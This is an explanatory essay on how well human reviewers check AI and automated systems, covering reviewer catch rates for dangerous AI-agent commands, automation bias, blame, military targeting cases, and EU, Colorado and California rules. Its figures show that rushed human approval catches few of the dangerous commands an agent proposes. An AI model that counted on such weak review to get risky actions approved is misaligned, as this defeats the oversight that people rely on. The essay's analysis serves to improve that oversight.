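In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose, with invented figures, that one command in 2,000 is dangerous and that answering a prompt takes two seconds. A programmer with the same catch rate would answer about 14,700 prompts, which would take about eight hours, for each dangerous command caught. The check is worth keeping if that command would have destroyed a week's work.

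Human review is much harder to justify once software checks the commands too. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers refused only six that the automatic check had allowed. At that rate, a programmer would have to answer about 350,000 prompts, which would take 195 hours of clicking, to catch one command that the software missed.

A reviewer can also do harm by reassuring everyone else. A developer may release a less accurate system because somebody will check its output, or a manager may skip an audit. If the reviewer's catch rate is c, the review does more harm than good once the machine's errors multiply by more than

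1 / (1 − c)

For a catch rate of 13.6% this is 1.16, so a 16% rise in the machine's errors cancels the benefit of the reviewer. For the 60% that Yan's participants achieved with plainly worded prompts, errors would have to rise to about two and a half times their original level. Nobody seems to have measured how much organisations relax when they add a reviewer, but if the check is weak, even a little relaxation could cancel its benefit.

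The public may feel reassured too. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, include a sample notice telling a student that an automated system helped to decide on a scholarship and that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student would reasonably assume that someone had read the application. The draft requires notices to be accurate, but a school might honestly use the same words to describe a two-second click.

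Keeping workers in practice is a better reason to have them do some of the work themselves than to keep a weak check, although some people defend weak checks this way. Jovchevski and colleagues describe gradual loss of skill as a well-recognised effect of automation bias, and a doctor who relays an AI's readings gets little practice at reading scans. A hospital that wants its doctors to cope when the AI fails could give them some scans to read without it, which would also show how well they do alone.

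People may also want a person involved regardless of how many errors that person catches, as some of the deaf viewers in the captioning study did. That is a good reason to keep one, but someone who asks for a human decision presumably wants a person who might decide differently. An appeal to someone with an hour to consider the case would probably offer that, while a reviewer who relays everything doesn't.

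### Responsibility without control

Making a named person responsible may encourage them to take care, and it gives anyone harmed somebody to question. But it is fair only if that person could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it in the same way.

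People do seem to assign blame this way in medicine. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who noted that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to the doctor's apparent control over how the technology is used.

Jovchevski and colleagues think an operator who follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach is plausibly negligent. An operator who sees that evidence and defers anyway fails in a duty to exercise judgement. In their view, neither charge applies to someone with an unreasonable workload. By this standard, the Citigroup trader, who had the correct total on the screen and no urgent deadline, is easier to blame than an interpreter with half a second to check a number. Even so, the regulators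 fined Citigroup £61.6 million for the firm's own failures.

Even when operators have the evidence that a suggestion is wrong, the system's design may deserve much of the blame. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. One could fault these pilots for not looking at the instruments, but whoever chose a checklist that triples the error rate is surely answerable too.

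In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 by mistake, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, yet followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats. An operator who knows that a system is unreliable still can't tell from that alone whether it is wrong about the aircraft approaching now.

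The most disputed reports of approvals within seconds come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said they spent about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system marked, just to make sure the target was male, before authorising a bombing. In a statement published by *The Guardian*, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Neither that requirement nor one officer's account shows how long analysts typically spent on each target. The army's approval records would be better evidence.

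### Rules in Europe, Colorado and California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that classifies emergency calls, so an alert like Copenhagen's would probably have to comply.

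The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to help much on its own, since the bias persists after training, and programmers who had heard of security problems with AI agents were no more careful than others. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and generally requires two people to verify each match separately. If each person caught 14% of the wrong matches, and missing one didn't make the other more likely to miss it, together they would catch 26%. But both would be comparing the same two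 faces, so they would probably miss many of the same errors.

Colorado makes the organisation prove that its review is real. The General Assembly's law covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or a home. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

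The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, which presumes that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. That phrase doesn't specify how much time is enough.

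The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

An employer may also point to decisions that went against the AI's output. These are weak evidence of checking, because Reviewer A, who refused 3% of suggestions at random, would produce plenty of them. An employer could even tell recruiters to reject the AI's top-ranked candidate now and then. Showing that recruiters catch seeded errors would be far more convincing. A judgement the recruiter recorded before seeing the AI's output would also be better evidence, because the output could not have influenced it.

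When a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. A candidate who then asks for a human review must get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist with the review. This gives the reviewer weeks instead of seconds, but only for candidates who ask, and the job may have gone to someone else by then. The law also limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable".

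Companies don't yet know how strictly Colorado will apply any of this. Staney notes that the rules are not yet final, and that a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. While the rules were still in draft, the attorney general promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asked for at least a year to comply.

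California's rules start on the same day but apply only where a business makes a significant decision without "human involvement". Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply to a company whose recruiters merely relay the machine's choices. The definition sets no minimum review time, though a recruiter with three seconds could hardly analyse anything. Businesses must usually also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

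Both states give companies a reason to document careful reviews. That could improve the reviews or only the paperwork, and regulators will struggle to tell which unless they ask for catch rates and false rejection rates.

### When it is safer to agree

Fear of a lawsuit can push a reviewer towards relaying. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with mock juries in an *NEJM AI* study that Bettelheim describes. In one simulated case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and the patient died. Jurors sided with the plaintiff 78.7% of the time. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim doesn't give the lower figures, so the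 size of the effect is unclear from the article.

These cases involve only radiologists who were wrong to dismiss the AI's warning. Juries don't hear about radiologists who rightly dismiss a false alarm and spare the patient a needless scan, so doctors can expect to be blamed for their wrong dismissals without getting credit for sparing patients those scans.

A rough calculation shows how this changes what a doctor does. If p is the chance that the AI's flag is right, a doctor who considers only their own interests will dismiss it when

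p × (cost to the doctor of a missed illness) < cost to the doctor of a follow-up scan

Suppose, with invented figures, that ordering another scan takes $20 of the doctor's time, and that missing a bleed the AI had flagged would cost the doctor $200,000 in damages, lost work and distress. The doctor will dismiss the flag only if the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the scan costs the patient and the hospital $1,000, and that a missed bleed does them $1 million of harm. For them, dismissing the flag makes sense whenever the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A doctor who puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 will therefore order the scan, even though it isn't worth it for the patient and the hospital.

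If the doctor can rarely be sure enough to go below 1 in 10,000, they will accept nearly every flag, however carefully they read the scan. Their approval rate will be close to that of someone who never reads it. Eventually they may see little point in reading closely. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, argues in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that doctors can also face legal jeopardy for following an AI's advice if that advice departs from the usual standard of care. An unusual drug dose might depart from that standard, though an extra scan seldom does. Doctors therefore have more reason to relay an AI's warnings than its bolder suggestions. Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI so far, so doctors may be responding to a legal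 risk that courts have hardly begun to define.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants legislation to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. The AMA represents the people such laws would protect. Complete protection from liability could remove one of doctors' reasons to check the AI's suggestions. A narrower law could protect doctors who record a sensible reason for disagreeing with the AI, even if they turn out to be wrong.

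The AMA also wants AI developers and health-care organisations to take on responsibilities of their own, according to a brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association is pressing for laws that would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. That disclosure could help doctors in court, because fewer of Bernstein's mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

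Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing a malpractice case. Radiologists who have only seconds for each flag can't use that defence, and the hospital usually decides how many scans they must read in a day.
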